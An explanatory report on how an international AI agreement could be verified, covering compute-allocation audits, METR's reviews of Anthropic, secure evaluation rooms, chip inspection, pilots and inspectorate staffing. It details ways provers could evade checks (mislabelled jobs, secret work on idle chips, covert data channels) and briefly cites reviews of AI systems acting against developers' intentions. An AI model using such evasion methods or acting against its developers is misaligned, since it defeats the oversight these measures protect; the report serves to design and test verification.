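If a company's 5,000 employees each send 100 messages a day, inspectors receive half a million. Software that flags one in a thousand would leave 500 to read, which at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, or a day's work for five or six people. Supporters suggest that either the company's own AI agents or outside agents that the inspectors trust could do the first reading. Under a treaty, the company's agents would be a poor choice, because the company could train them to ignore a particular project.

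Understanding the flagged messages is harder. "The small run looks good, scale it up" could refer to a permitted experiment or to the start of a forbidden one. A researcher would ask how many chips the larger run would use, then look for the job in the log. People who know a rival government reads their messages will discuss anything forbidden in person.

Interviews can reveal some of what staff never write down. The inspectors should draw names at random from the payroll, because a company would suggest its most reliable people. They could ask an engineer which jobs she started last week, who asked for them and which ones failed, then compare her answers with the log and with those of a colleague interviewed separately. An experienced investigator can do most of this without knowing much about AI. But if the engineer says that 2,000 AI chips spent a week removing duplicate documents from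 a data set, only someone who has prepared training data would know that this normally needs far fewer chips.

A right to hold interviews doesn't guarantee honest answers. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people in private. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported two months later that they had requested private interviews with about 11 people in Baghdad, all of whom would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing their government disliked. An engineer on a secret military project would have the same worry, so inspectors would still need a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

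### Exposing a company's secrets

Inspectors with this much access would learn how a company trains its models, and perhaps which security holes it has not yet fixed. Supporters of inspections argue that a rival state can already steal most of this. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. An intelligence agency can bribe or threaten them, or break into the company's network. On this view, a country that raced ahead would lose its secrets anyway, so inspections would reveal little more.

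The reply is persuasive for general ideas, which people remember when they leave a company, but weaker for details. An inspector would have the full, current record and could ask the engineer to explain it, whereas a spy usually gets only fragments, at some risk, and can't ask. The parties could reduce the damage by excluding model weights from the read-only access, since inspectors can identify a model by its hash. Governments would probably also want to exclude teams doing classified military work, but a forbidden project could then be hidden in those teams.

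The auditors would become targets for theft. In two security incidents that METR reported in 2026, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an inspectorate with live access to every leading AI company would attract much more capable attackers.

If a country refused to admit inspectors, supporters would fall back on export controls and even sabotage of its chip suppliers or training runs. These measures might slow the country's AI development, but they would not reveal what it was doing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, is more cautious about what is possible now. Because the technical tools aren't ready, countries that agreed to a training pause now would probably have to switch off their data centers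 and use inspectors and satellites to check. It is fairly easy to confirm that a data center is off, but letting it run during a pause would require the technical tools.

### Publishing how a company uses its chips

A company could reveal much less and still give outsiders something to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report what share of their computing goes to each use. An auditor would have to verify that the computing in view matches the report and that the company has no other computing out of view. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned this into a procedure:

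1. **Log every job.** The company keeps a database that shows who started each job, when it ran, on what type of chip and for how many chip-hours. Depending on the job, the entry also identifies the model, code or data. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies the agent.
2. **Add up the chip-hours.** The company converts the hours of different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours.
3. **Classify the jobs.** AI software and human reviewers separate *capabilities* work, which makes AI models more able, from everything else. The company also estimates how much computing sat idle.
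4. **Publish the result.** A report, perhaps every two weeks, gives the share for each use, the method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.
5. **Audit it.** An independent auditor verifies the report.

The conversion in the second step can change the answer a lot. Suppose a company runs its research on 10,000 B200s and serves customers on 10,000 H100s. Measured in chip-hours, research takes half of the computing. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the true share is 71%. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish their conversion ratios.

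Their illustrative figures show the kind of shift that a limit on capabilities work would require:

| Use of computing | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output also used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

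Capabilities work (the second and fourth rows) falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving themselves) by a year. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any one detail.

### Work for a financial auditor

Much of the audit resembles a financial audit, where an auditor checks whether the records are complete, whether separate records agree, whether a sample of entries is genuine, and who could have changed the records.

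To test whether the database is complete, the auditor starts with the number of chips the company owns or rents. A fleet of 200,000 chips has 67.2 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the database shows 62 million chip-hours of jobs and 4.7 million idle chip-hours, about 500,000 are missing, equivalent to 1,500 chips running full-time. The company may have taken some servers out for repair, in which case the repair records should list them.

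The auditor should give the idle hours at least as much attention, because a company could do secret work on chips that it reports as idle. Seven percent of this fleet is 14,000 chips, enough to finish the 90-day training run from the first section in about 64 days. The auditor should ask a technician for the meter readings of the halls that were reported as idle.

Invoices help auditors find computing that a developer does on other companies' chips. A developer could rent a data center through a subsidiary, or have a competitor's model write its research code. Neither would appear in the logs of the developer's own chips, but both would have to be paid for. An accountant who traces payments to cloud providers and AI companies is better placed to notice them than a machine-learning researcher.

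The auditor also has to test the company's *controls*, the rules and software that prevent errors and fraud. If a research manager can change a job's label from "capabilities" to "safety" without anyone's approval, the auditor should assume that someone eventually will. The auditor can test this by asking an employee to try it and checking whether the system blocks the change or at least records it.

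Customer privacy leaves a gap in the audit. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their text, so Dean and Larsen would log the account and the number of tokens but not the conversation. A front company posing as such a customer could do research without leaving any text for the auditor to read. The auditor can check who owns the largest of these accounts and whether they pay a normal price.

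### Deciding whether a job improves capabilities

An accountant can confirm that every job has a label, but it often takes a researcher to judge whether the label is right. Suppose a team trains a model to invent fewer facts. This makes the model both safer and more useful, and the team could sincerely call the project safety research. Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work, because their definition covers anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

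Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary of capabilities activities is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and that still slows progress when companies rename their projects to get around it. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting one that speeds up AI development. They would mostly ignore projects that use little compute.

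The definition would be trivial to apply if it counted everything an AI company does, but the company could then no longer shift its chips to safety research or serving customers, which a limit should encourage. As a compromise, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if disputes become too frequent. The auditor would then need less expert help, but safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else for the capped share.

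Some false labels are easier for an expert to spot. For example, a job labeled "safety evaluation" might train 500 small models with slightly different settings and keep the one that scores best at mathematics. Even if the paperwork were perfect, someone who has run safety evaluations would ask why this one had to train 500 models and score them on mathematics.

Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. If expert reviewers examined all 30 and found every label correct, they could be 95% confident that less than 10% of the computing reported outside the capabilities category was mislabelled. If the reviewers recognised only half of the false labels, that figure would rise to about 19%. An inspectorate could estimate how often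 its reviewers recognise false labels by mixing in projects whose correct labels it already knows.

### An error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen conclude that this basic scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company facing a limit would have strong reasons to look for loopholes. They list seven attacks, most of which interfere with the logging. They worry most about companies using outside computing and misclassifying capabilities work, since both can happen without an outright lie. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. They reached that figure by reasoning about possible attacks and defences, not by running a trial audit.

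If the 6% is a share of the company's whole fleet, a company that reported using exactly 15% for capabilities work might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allowed. That might be tolerable, since progress would still be much slower than at 66%, and a regulator could set the reported limit at 9% to keep actual use from exceeding 15%. But the same error would be far too large under an agreement that banned big training runs. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 6% is 12,000 chips, which could finish the 90-day run in 75 days.

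Cankaya doubts that totals such as the shares of compute used for training and inference would be enough for an international agreement, where a rival might gain a strategic advantage by cheating. Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or under a law with real penalties. They accept that executives could still lie, or that staff could hide something from them, but they expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if a false report could get them into trouble. This threat is more useful to a domestic regulator than to a treaty verifier, because an American court can punish an American executive for misreporting but has little power over an executive in Shenzhen whose government ordered the lie.

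### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of what outside experts can learn inside an AI company. However, Anthropic cooperated with the reviews, and they did not test compliance with a limit.

The first example shows why the reviewers had to be researchers. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risks of using AI to automate its own research, which relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey had problems with sample size, framing and the precision of its questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. A financial auditor could have confirmed that the answers were genuine and correctly totalled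 without noticing that they were weak evidence about the risk.

In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The October review covered AI systems acting against their developers' intentions (misalignment) in high-stakes settings. The November review covered the risks of automated research and was part of a broader assessment for which Anthropic shared extensive private data.

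In that assessment, METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, without payment. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

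METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. A small expert team could therefore answer a difficult question about a company's research in less than three months, though with a wide margin of error.

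Inside access also revealed an estimate that Anthropic had not made public. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

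Readers still have to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to report that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A treaty inspectorate would need at least that right, or a prover could withhold the decisive evidence without anyone outside finding out.

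A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to provide the missing information and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The refusal is relevant to the claim that inspections would expose little that rivals can't already steal. Anthropic let a few chosen researchers see its secrets but would not show them to legislators in a friendly country, and it would presumably object far more strongly to inspectors from China.

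### The auditors due by December 31

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The commitment adds a deadline to an accord they signed with the White House in September. According to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), each company will also form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

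Few organisations have all the skills for the job. A large accounting firm has people who can test records and controls at six companies at once, but few of them could judge a training experiment. METR and similar groups have that expertise but too few staff. If METR gave all six companies a review like Anthropic's at the same time, it would need about 15 full-time researchers for eleven weeks to answer one question about each. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a reviewer's experience can go out of date within a few years.

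A team that combined accountants and researchers would make better use of both. The accountants would check that the records of chips, hours and bills agree, then give the researchers a short list of large jobs with doubtful labels. The researchers would need recent experience of training large models, and could not have shares in the company under review or a job offer from it. But the companies' December commitments concern safety controls, so an audit could satisfy them without counting chips. To make the audits useful for checking limits on computing, the companies would have to add compute disclosure to the auditors' contracts.

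## Building and testing the verification equipment

An auditor with access to a company's records can check how many chip-hours a job used. To check what the job did, someone has to rerun part of it on machines that can handle the company's secrets for years while releasing almost no information. Specialists also have to examine the machines' parts for sabotage and try to break the finished system before a hostile government does.

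### Three racks in a guarded room

The secure evaluation cluster that reruns sampled jobs could be as small as three server racks inside the prover's data center, according to Cankaya. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a set of machines with different components and software, and all three sets have to agree on a result before it leaves the room.

This arrangement lets each party rely mainly on its own machines. To get a forbidden job approved, the prover would have to control both the verifier's set and the third party's. Suppose it has a 10% chance of breaking into each. If the two sets' weaknesses are unrelated, its chance of controlling both is 1%. If both sets contain the same flawed network card, the chance could stay at 10%, so the third party's set adds protection only if its parts come from a different source than the verifier's.

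Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are so complicated that even their owner can't be sure they're trustworthy. An Nvidia H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors. Cankaya therefore splits each party's verification equipment into two parts. A small, simple computer keeps the recorded answer, sends only the question to a fast AI server, and compares the server's answer with the recorded one. The simple computer has to be secure, but it might be small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its design is correct. In an academic prototype called TrustGuard, the device that checked a processor's output took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

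The prover will worry most about the verifier's machines, because they handle the prover's model weights and customer data. Challenges from the verifier arrive on a one-way optical fiber, which has only a laser at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end. The prover also watches the fiber for light traveling the wrong way. Results leave through a box that the prover controls, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light. This removes any message hidden in the light's brightness or color, and random delays remove messages hidden in the timing. The verifier has no reason to trust the box, so a splitter sends a copy of the box's output back to the verifier's machine for comparison.

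Both governments have to trust the splitters and other simple optical parts. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. If that isn't enough, the inspector can swap in a spare and send the original to a laboratory, because a splitter stores no data. But the prover would probably insist that any computer that has processed secret weights be destroyed on site, so each party has to examine its computers before they enter the room.

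Guards and cameras would have to watch the room continuously, because Cankaya doubts that seals alone would stop a state with unknown capabilities. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, so a hundred rooms with one guard from each side would need about a thousand guards. Cankaya also leaves some practical questions open, including how to power the room without letting secrets leak through the supply, and who installs each party's machines.

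### A data center that belongs to neither side

Three racks are enough to check chatbot answers, but not to replay a large training run. The replays in the earlier trillion-weight example would occupy 1,000 chips for 104 days. If three parties each supplied 1,000 chips, the cluster would draw about 4 megawatts.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together. It would work like this:

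1. The prover's own data center produces cryptographic commitments to its code, data and weights while the work takes place.
2. The prover later sends the originals to the neutral data center in encrypted form.
3. The verifier sends its tests, which it may keep secret so that the prover can't prepare a model to pass them.
4. The neutral data center checks the originals against the commitments, runs the tests, and releases only the results.

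Both sides inspect the hardware before it is used and monitor it afterwards. The tests need checking too, because a dishonest verifier could write a test whose results hide part of a secret model. Harack and colleagues suggest developing *meta-evaluations* to check that a private test does what its owner claims, though they don't expect these to be perfect.

The commitments could come from network taps or from *confidential computing*, a security feature in some recent chips that keeps data hidden during a calculation and proves which program ran. OpenMined's code-inspection demonstration depended on this family of technologies, as Lawfare explains. But participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* noted that confidential computing gives limited protection against skilled physical attacks, and that current versions typically can't handle the largest models. Harack and colleagues want to run both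 methods in parallel, so that the taps would still work if the chips had a flaw.

Cankaya's stricter default keeps confidential data inside the prover's building, even when it is encrypted, so every site needs a guarded evaluation room. A joint data center needs fewer guards, but a single break-in could expose secrets from several companies. A treaty could combine the two by checking inference on site and sending only sampled segments of training to the joint data center. Governments would still have to agree on where to put the data center, because the host country could seize the machines if the treaty collapsed.

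### Why rivals distrust each other's chips

A government that buys a rival's chip can't see how the factory made it. According to Harack and colleagues, the maker guards the design, production spans several countries, and nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a cutting-edge chip once it's built. Even a network tap contains a complicated signal processor, which turns pulses of light into bits. Securing the supply of such processors for just one government takes years.

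Nuclear inspectors faced a smaller version of this problem when they wanted to confirm that a container held a real warhead without learning the warhead's design from its radiation. A system called CIVET analyzed the radiation using jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. It showed inspectors only whether the object had passed. A similar system, TRIS, used custom hardware for one specific comparison. An evaluation cluster can't be that simple, because it has to run large models and new screening programs.

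Taps, sensors and other devices outside the AI chips don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so they could be made on older production lines. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could then produce the parts together or test them afterwards without damaging them. Speakers at the AViD workshop also discussed open-source hardware, whose designs outsiders could inspect, and cheaper mathematical proofs that could eliminate many vulnerabilities.

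Another answer is to duplicate the device. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes a tap in which optical splitters send the same traffic to each party's processor. Each government trusts only its own processor and can see whether the other's has behaved correctly. The design comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes placing these taps on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Engineers still have to work out what happens when the processors disagree, since a prover that could block the alarm by causing a fault would have a reason to cause one.

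Duplicate devices help only if their makers are independent. Much of this equipment would use *FPGAs*, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Two American companies, AMD and Altera, dominate the FPGA market, so China would probably insist on building its device from Chinese FPGAs, even if they were slower.

### Looking inside a chip

A suspicious circuit board is easier to examine than a chip. A technician can photograph it, X-ray it to reveal hidden wiring and compare the images with those of a reference board from the same production run. If they match, the technician can still read out the built-in software and compare its hash with the manufacturer's.

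A laboratory has to destroy a chip to examine it thoroughly. Staff dissolve the packaging, grind away the chip layer by layer, and take thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software then joins the pictures and compares them with the design. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, tested the method in 2023 on four chips of different generations and found 37 of the 40 small differences between the chips and their design files. All three misses were on the newest chip, whose manufacturing technology was already more than a decade old.

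The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million *cells*, small groups of transistors. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. The laboratory also needs the design file, which Nvidia or Huawei would be very reluctant to give a rival government. Comparing two finished chips removes the need for the file, but if the factory altered the whole production run, the reference chip would contain the same sabotage. A change to the chemical treatment of the silicon might not show up in the pictures.

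X-rays can image a chip's wiring without grinding away its layers. In 2019, Swiss researchers took about 60 hours to image a spot 40 micrometres across in fine detail. At that speed, imaging an AI processor of 800 square millimetres would take more than 4,000 years. Newer X-ray sources are much faster, but routine scans of whole AI chips are still far off.

Destructive testing is better suited to small monitoring devices, because the parties can afford spares. If one side delivers 20 identical taps, the other can pick ten at random to cut open and install the rest. If the maker sabotaged five of the 20, the chance that all five would be among those installed is less than 2%. If the maker altered only one, there would still be a 50% chance that the laboratory cut it open. This method detects only changes that the laboratory can recognise, but there is no secret data to remove from the tested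 devices, because they have never held any.

Chip makers already use this equipment to find manufacturing faults, and specialist companies sell the same kind of analysis. In 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and identified the Chinese manufacturing process used to make its main processor. The US Defense Department also has laboratories that look for sabotaged electronics. Technicians can prepare samples and operate the microscopes, while specialists decide whether a strange circuit is a flaw, a late design change or a back door. Neither government would accept the other's laboratory findings as final, so each would want its own laboratory.

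### Two pilots

Amodo is building a pilot system for recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, the method that measures whether a model would have chosen the same words. Amodo aims to get parts that researchers have tested separately to work together. Different teams at the company are working on hashing network traffic, analyzing power use and wiping memory.

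Amodo is also investigating whether splitters work on the fastest cables in a data center. A splitter diverts some of the light, which may leave too little for the receiving machine on those cables. If enough remains, engineers could quickly add cheap taps to the links between chips, which would make training much easier to monitor. If not, they may have to use taps only on the slower cables that connect the cluster to the outside.

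Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the other pilot, which uses two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs real jobs on its machines. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what jobs they do and which model they have loaded. A control board in each server starts before the main computer, checks the components' built-in software and signs the power readings. Security features in the processors identify the model, while a programmable network card measures and restricts traffic. Another machine compares this evidence with a signed list of jobs and issues a receipt linked to the previous one, so nobody can remove a receipt from the middle without detection.

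Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute's red team tries to break it, following a test plan that the team writes and Lucid doesn't see beforehand. The team will try to replace built-in software, forge the chips' identity, fake power readings, route traffic through hidden channels and physically tamper with the machines. Lucid has agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. Lucid wants the system to detect unauthorised moves of chips and excess network traffic, and to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of at most 10%.

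That would be a respectable result for 16 chips, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the computing capacity of 10,000 chips, enough for the 90-day run from the first section. A treaty verifier would need a smaller error or a second source of evidence. Lucid says the system is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody has worked out how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The design also relies heavily on security features in the chips, which rival governments may not trust, so Lucid plans to develop recomputation for later tests.

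Neither company's account includes results from a completed attack. Lucid allows 18 months for its project. It cites a review of the field in which Amodo found that the algorithms had progressed much further than the systems around them. Amodo rated tap installation, physical protection and the security of recomputation servers as "not on track", and red-team testing of recomputation had not started.

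### The people the builders can't find

The whole field had only about 15 full-time engineers in August 2026, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* by Tom Milton, who runs Amodo. He estimates that it had spent less than £15 million in total, and that fewer than three projects had more than five full-time staff. Milton wants Britain to fund this work and admits that his company would benefit, but his numbers fit Cankaya's description of a tiny field short of both money and people. Cankaya's list of the technical skills it needs is long:

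| Profession | What they would do |
|---|---|
| FPGA engineers | Build taps that hash traffic at full speed |
| High-frequency trading hardware specialists | Process network data with very little delay |
| Data-center network engineers | Fit taps without disrupting the prover's work |
| Silicon photonics experts | Split and measure light on fast cables |
| Analog and mixed-signal engineers | Build sensors and block leaks through radio or power lines |
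| Cryptographers | Design commitments and proofs |
| Formal verification researchers | Prove that simple devices do only what they should |
| Machine-learning systems engineers | Make reruns match the original work |
| Hardware security specialists and independent hackers | Break the equipment and help repair it |

Most of these people don't need to know how to train an AI model. Banks, telephone companies and cloud providers employ many network and FPGA engineers, so an inspectorate with enough money could hire some of them and teach them the rest. Early pilots can use programmable network cards, which are easier to work with than FPGAs but less secure.

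People who can test the equipment by attacking it are harder to find. Milton says serious red-team testing needs experience of both state-level attack and defense. Most people with that experience work for intelligence agencies, which may not want to reveal their best methods in order to improve a device that a rival will also use. Cankaya is also looking for founders, program managers, arms-control veterans and people who know China's AI industry, since someone has to order the parts, run the project and persuade both governments to look at it.

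### Months, years and money

Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip could take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. That estimate doesn't include guarding the devices, testing them with attacks or persuading both governments to accept the results. They think a robust system for checking rules on data-center computing is possible within a few years. A summary table in their report more cautiously classes such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

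Changes to the chips would take longer. IFP, a US think tank, proposes adding a *guarantee processor*, which would check claims about a chip's work, and an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it. IFP estimates that a mature prototype would take three years and cost about $30 million, so a program started in 2027 would finish in 2030. Manufacturers would then typically need at least two years to put the design into new chips, and owners would keep using their older chips for some time after that.

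Prototypes cost little compared with installation. A fleet of 200,000 chips at $30,000 each costs $6 billion. Cankaya's target is for monitoring to cost at most 10% of that, or $600 million, and ideally 1%, or $60 million. Even $60 million is about three times what Milton thinks the whole field has spent on research so far.

The most detailed proposal for using this equipment is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation. Under the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips and move them into licensed data centers that both countries could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The contributor has recommended grants for organisations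 developing it.

The plan's designers expect to locate 98.5% of chips and estimate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If a country had a million H100-class chips, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000, enough to finish the 90-day run in 60 days. If the estimate of a decade is right, the plan could still prevent a decisive advantage even if the country secretly did a training run that clearly broke a strict cap.

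| Equipment | Estimated time | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Devices outside the chip | As little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Pilot with 16 chips, after outside attacks | 18 months | Lucid Computing |
| Monitoring technology for Plan A | 1–2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Prototype of new security features for chips | 3 years | IFP |
| System for checking data-center rules | A few years | Harack and colleagues |

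In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts the schedule because the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, even though the project's own assessment lists many essential systems as nonexistent. He also disputes the claim that the system would work without trust, since both countries would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes. He would start with limited inspections of declared civilian sites and concessions that either side could reverse.

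His objection to the schedule is persuasive. Lucid expects to spend 18 months on two servers, and a schedule of one or two years leaves little time to fix the flaws attackers find and then mass-produce the equipment. More money could speed up some of this work, because separate teams could work on taps, evaluation clusters and enclosures at the same time. One priority for further work in *Plan A* is the capacity to fit existing data centers with equipment that restricts them to inference. That is a narrower job than monitoring everything a chip might do, so engineers could probably finish it sooner.

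Better equipment would not address the worry, raised by some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement, that researchers will find a learning algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI can run on modest hardware outside any monitored data center. The project replied that its plan includes significant efforts to slow progress in algorithms. Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario, would rely mainly on restricting the supply of chips, which would also leave fewer new sites to equip.

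### What the two sides could share

Governments could share the designs, the optical parts and the results of public attacks. Lucid intends to publish its architecture, its formats for job lists and receipts, and its methods of attack, so that other teams can reuse them. Sharing a failed design is also useful because it keeps other teams from repeating its mistakes.

Governments could experiment together before signing an agreement. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of estimating their size. Britain ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. Milton proposes similar trials in British data centers. The United States and China could begin with clusters used for weather forecasting,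 where a leak would do little harm.

Each government would insist on building the computers that only it trusts, the secret keys inside them, and the software tools used to program them. It would also keep some of its tests secret. Newly discovered weaknesses would be harder to handle, because a government that found one in its rival's machine might want to save it for spying, even though reporting it would make the agreement safer. A treaty could require disclosure, but neither side could easily check what the other's hackers had found.

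China would need its own builders for this equipment, but Cankaya reported after an early workshop that there was essentially no Chinese research community focused on treaty verification. China has plenty of chip and network engineers who could learn the work. Until some of them do, China's half of the cross-checking system has no obvious builder, and a British or American company can't build it for China.

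## Staffing and training an inspectorate

A few dozen engineers could design the verification equipment, but using it at every declared site would take hundreds of inspectors, plus analysts and technicians to support them. The number depends on choices that no government has made, so the estimate here is illustrative.

Suppose an agreement covers 300 sites, and a four-person team visits each site four times a year. Each visit takes every team member ten working days: two to prepare, two to travel, five on site and one to write the report.

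300 sites × 4 visits × 4 people × 10 days = 48,000 person-days a year

If an inspector works 200 days a year after holidays, illness and training, the inspectorate needs 240 inspectors.

Two pairs of inspectors who spend five eight-hour days opening servers, at 20 minutes per server, can check 240. That gives them a 91% chance of noticing if 1% of the servers are missing, but leaves no time to measure rooms or trace cables. Seals from earlier visits would save some of this work, though the largest sites would probably still need bigger teams.

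### The assumption that matters most

Doubling the number of sites, visits per site, inspectors per team or days per visit doubles the number of inspectors needed. The most important assumptions to check are therefore those that could be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

| Change to the estimate | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| Teams of six | 360 |
| 52 days in the field per inspector each year | About 650 |
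| Monthly visits | 720 |
| 3,000 sites | 2,400 |
| Two people at all 300 sites around the clock | 3,000 |

The number of staff needed depends most on whether inspectors are permanently present. If a treaty put a guarded evaluation room in each of 300 data centers, with one guard from each side on duty around the clock, it would need 3,000 guards, assuming five people to cover each post. That is ten per site, whereas up to 30 Americans monitored a single factory at Votkinsk.

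Cameras and sensors are a cheaper way to watch a site between visits. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities remotely. Its equipment fails in fewer than one in a thousand uses, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). But a camera can't stop anyone from entering an evaluation room, so some posts would still need people.

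The number of sites to inspect depends on the smallest site the treaty covers. Epoch AI's 86 sites hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, while MIRI's draft treaty would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which could mean thousands of sites. Small sites need less attention, though. Sending two people to each of 2,700 small sites once a year, for four working days per visit, would take 108 more inspectors, not 2,160. The IAEA sets priorities similarly, by estimating how long a country would need to make material for a weapon by each possible route and checking the shortest routes most often.

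The assumption of 200 working days per inspector could be badly wrong. The IAEA's *Safeguards*, an issue of its bulletin from about 2022, counted about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to sites. In 2023 the agency spent 14,302 days in the field, or about 52 for each of them. The 1,200 data-center visits would take 33,600 field days, including travel, which is more than twice the IAEA's total. Each of the 240 inspectors would be away for 140 days a year. At 52 field days each, the same visits would take about 650 people. An AI inspectorate could keep its inspectors in the field for longer by giving their desk work to other staff, but it would have to hire those staff too.

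### What two existing inspectorates cost

The IAEA's nearest counterpart is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants that could make new ones.

| | IAEA | OPCW | AI inspectorate (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | About 275 | About 100 | 240–650 |
| Checks in a year | More than 3,000 | 210 at industrial sites | 1,200 |
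| Verification budget for 2026 | €171.4 million | €33.2 million | €150–400 million |

The IAEA made 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 locations in 2024. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives its verification budget. The OPCW (2025) set aside €33.2 million out of €82.9 million for verification. It plans 210 industrial inspections in 2026 and 241, the usual number before the pandemic, in 2027, according to the Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025).

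The cost range for an AI inspectorate assumes the inspectorate would spend about €620,000 per inspector, as the IAEA does. Most of that doesn't go to inspectors. Of the roughly 870 people in the IAEA's safeguards department, about 595 do other work, such as analyzing samples and maintaining equipment. At the same ratio, 240 inspectors would need about 520 other staff.

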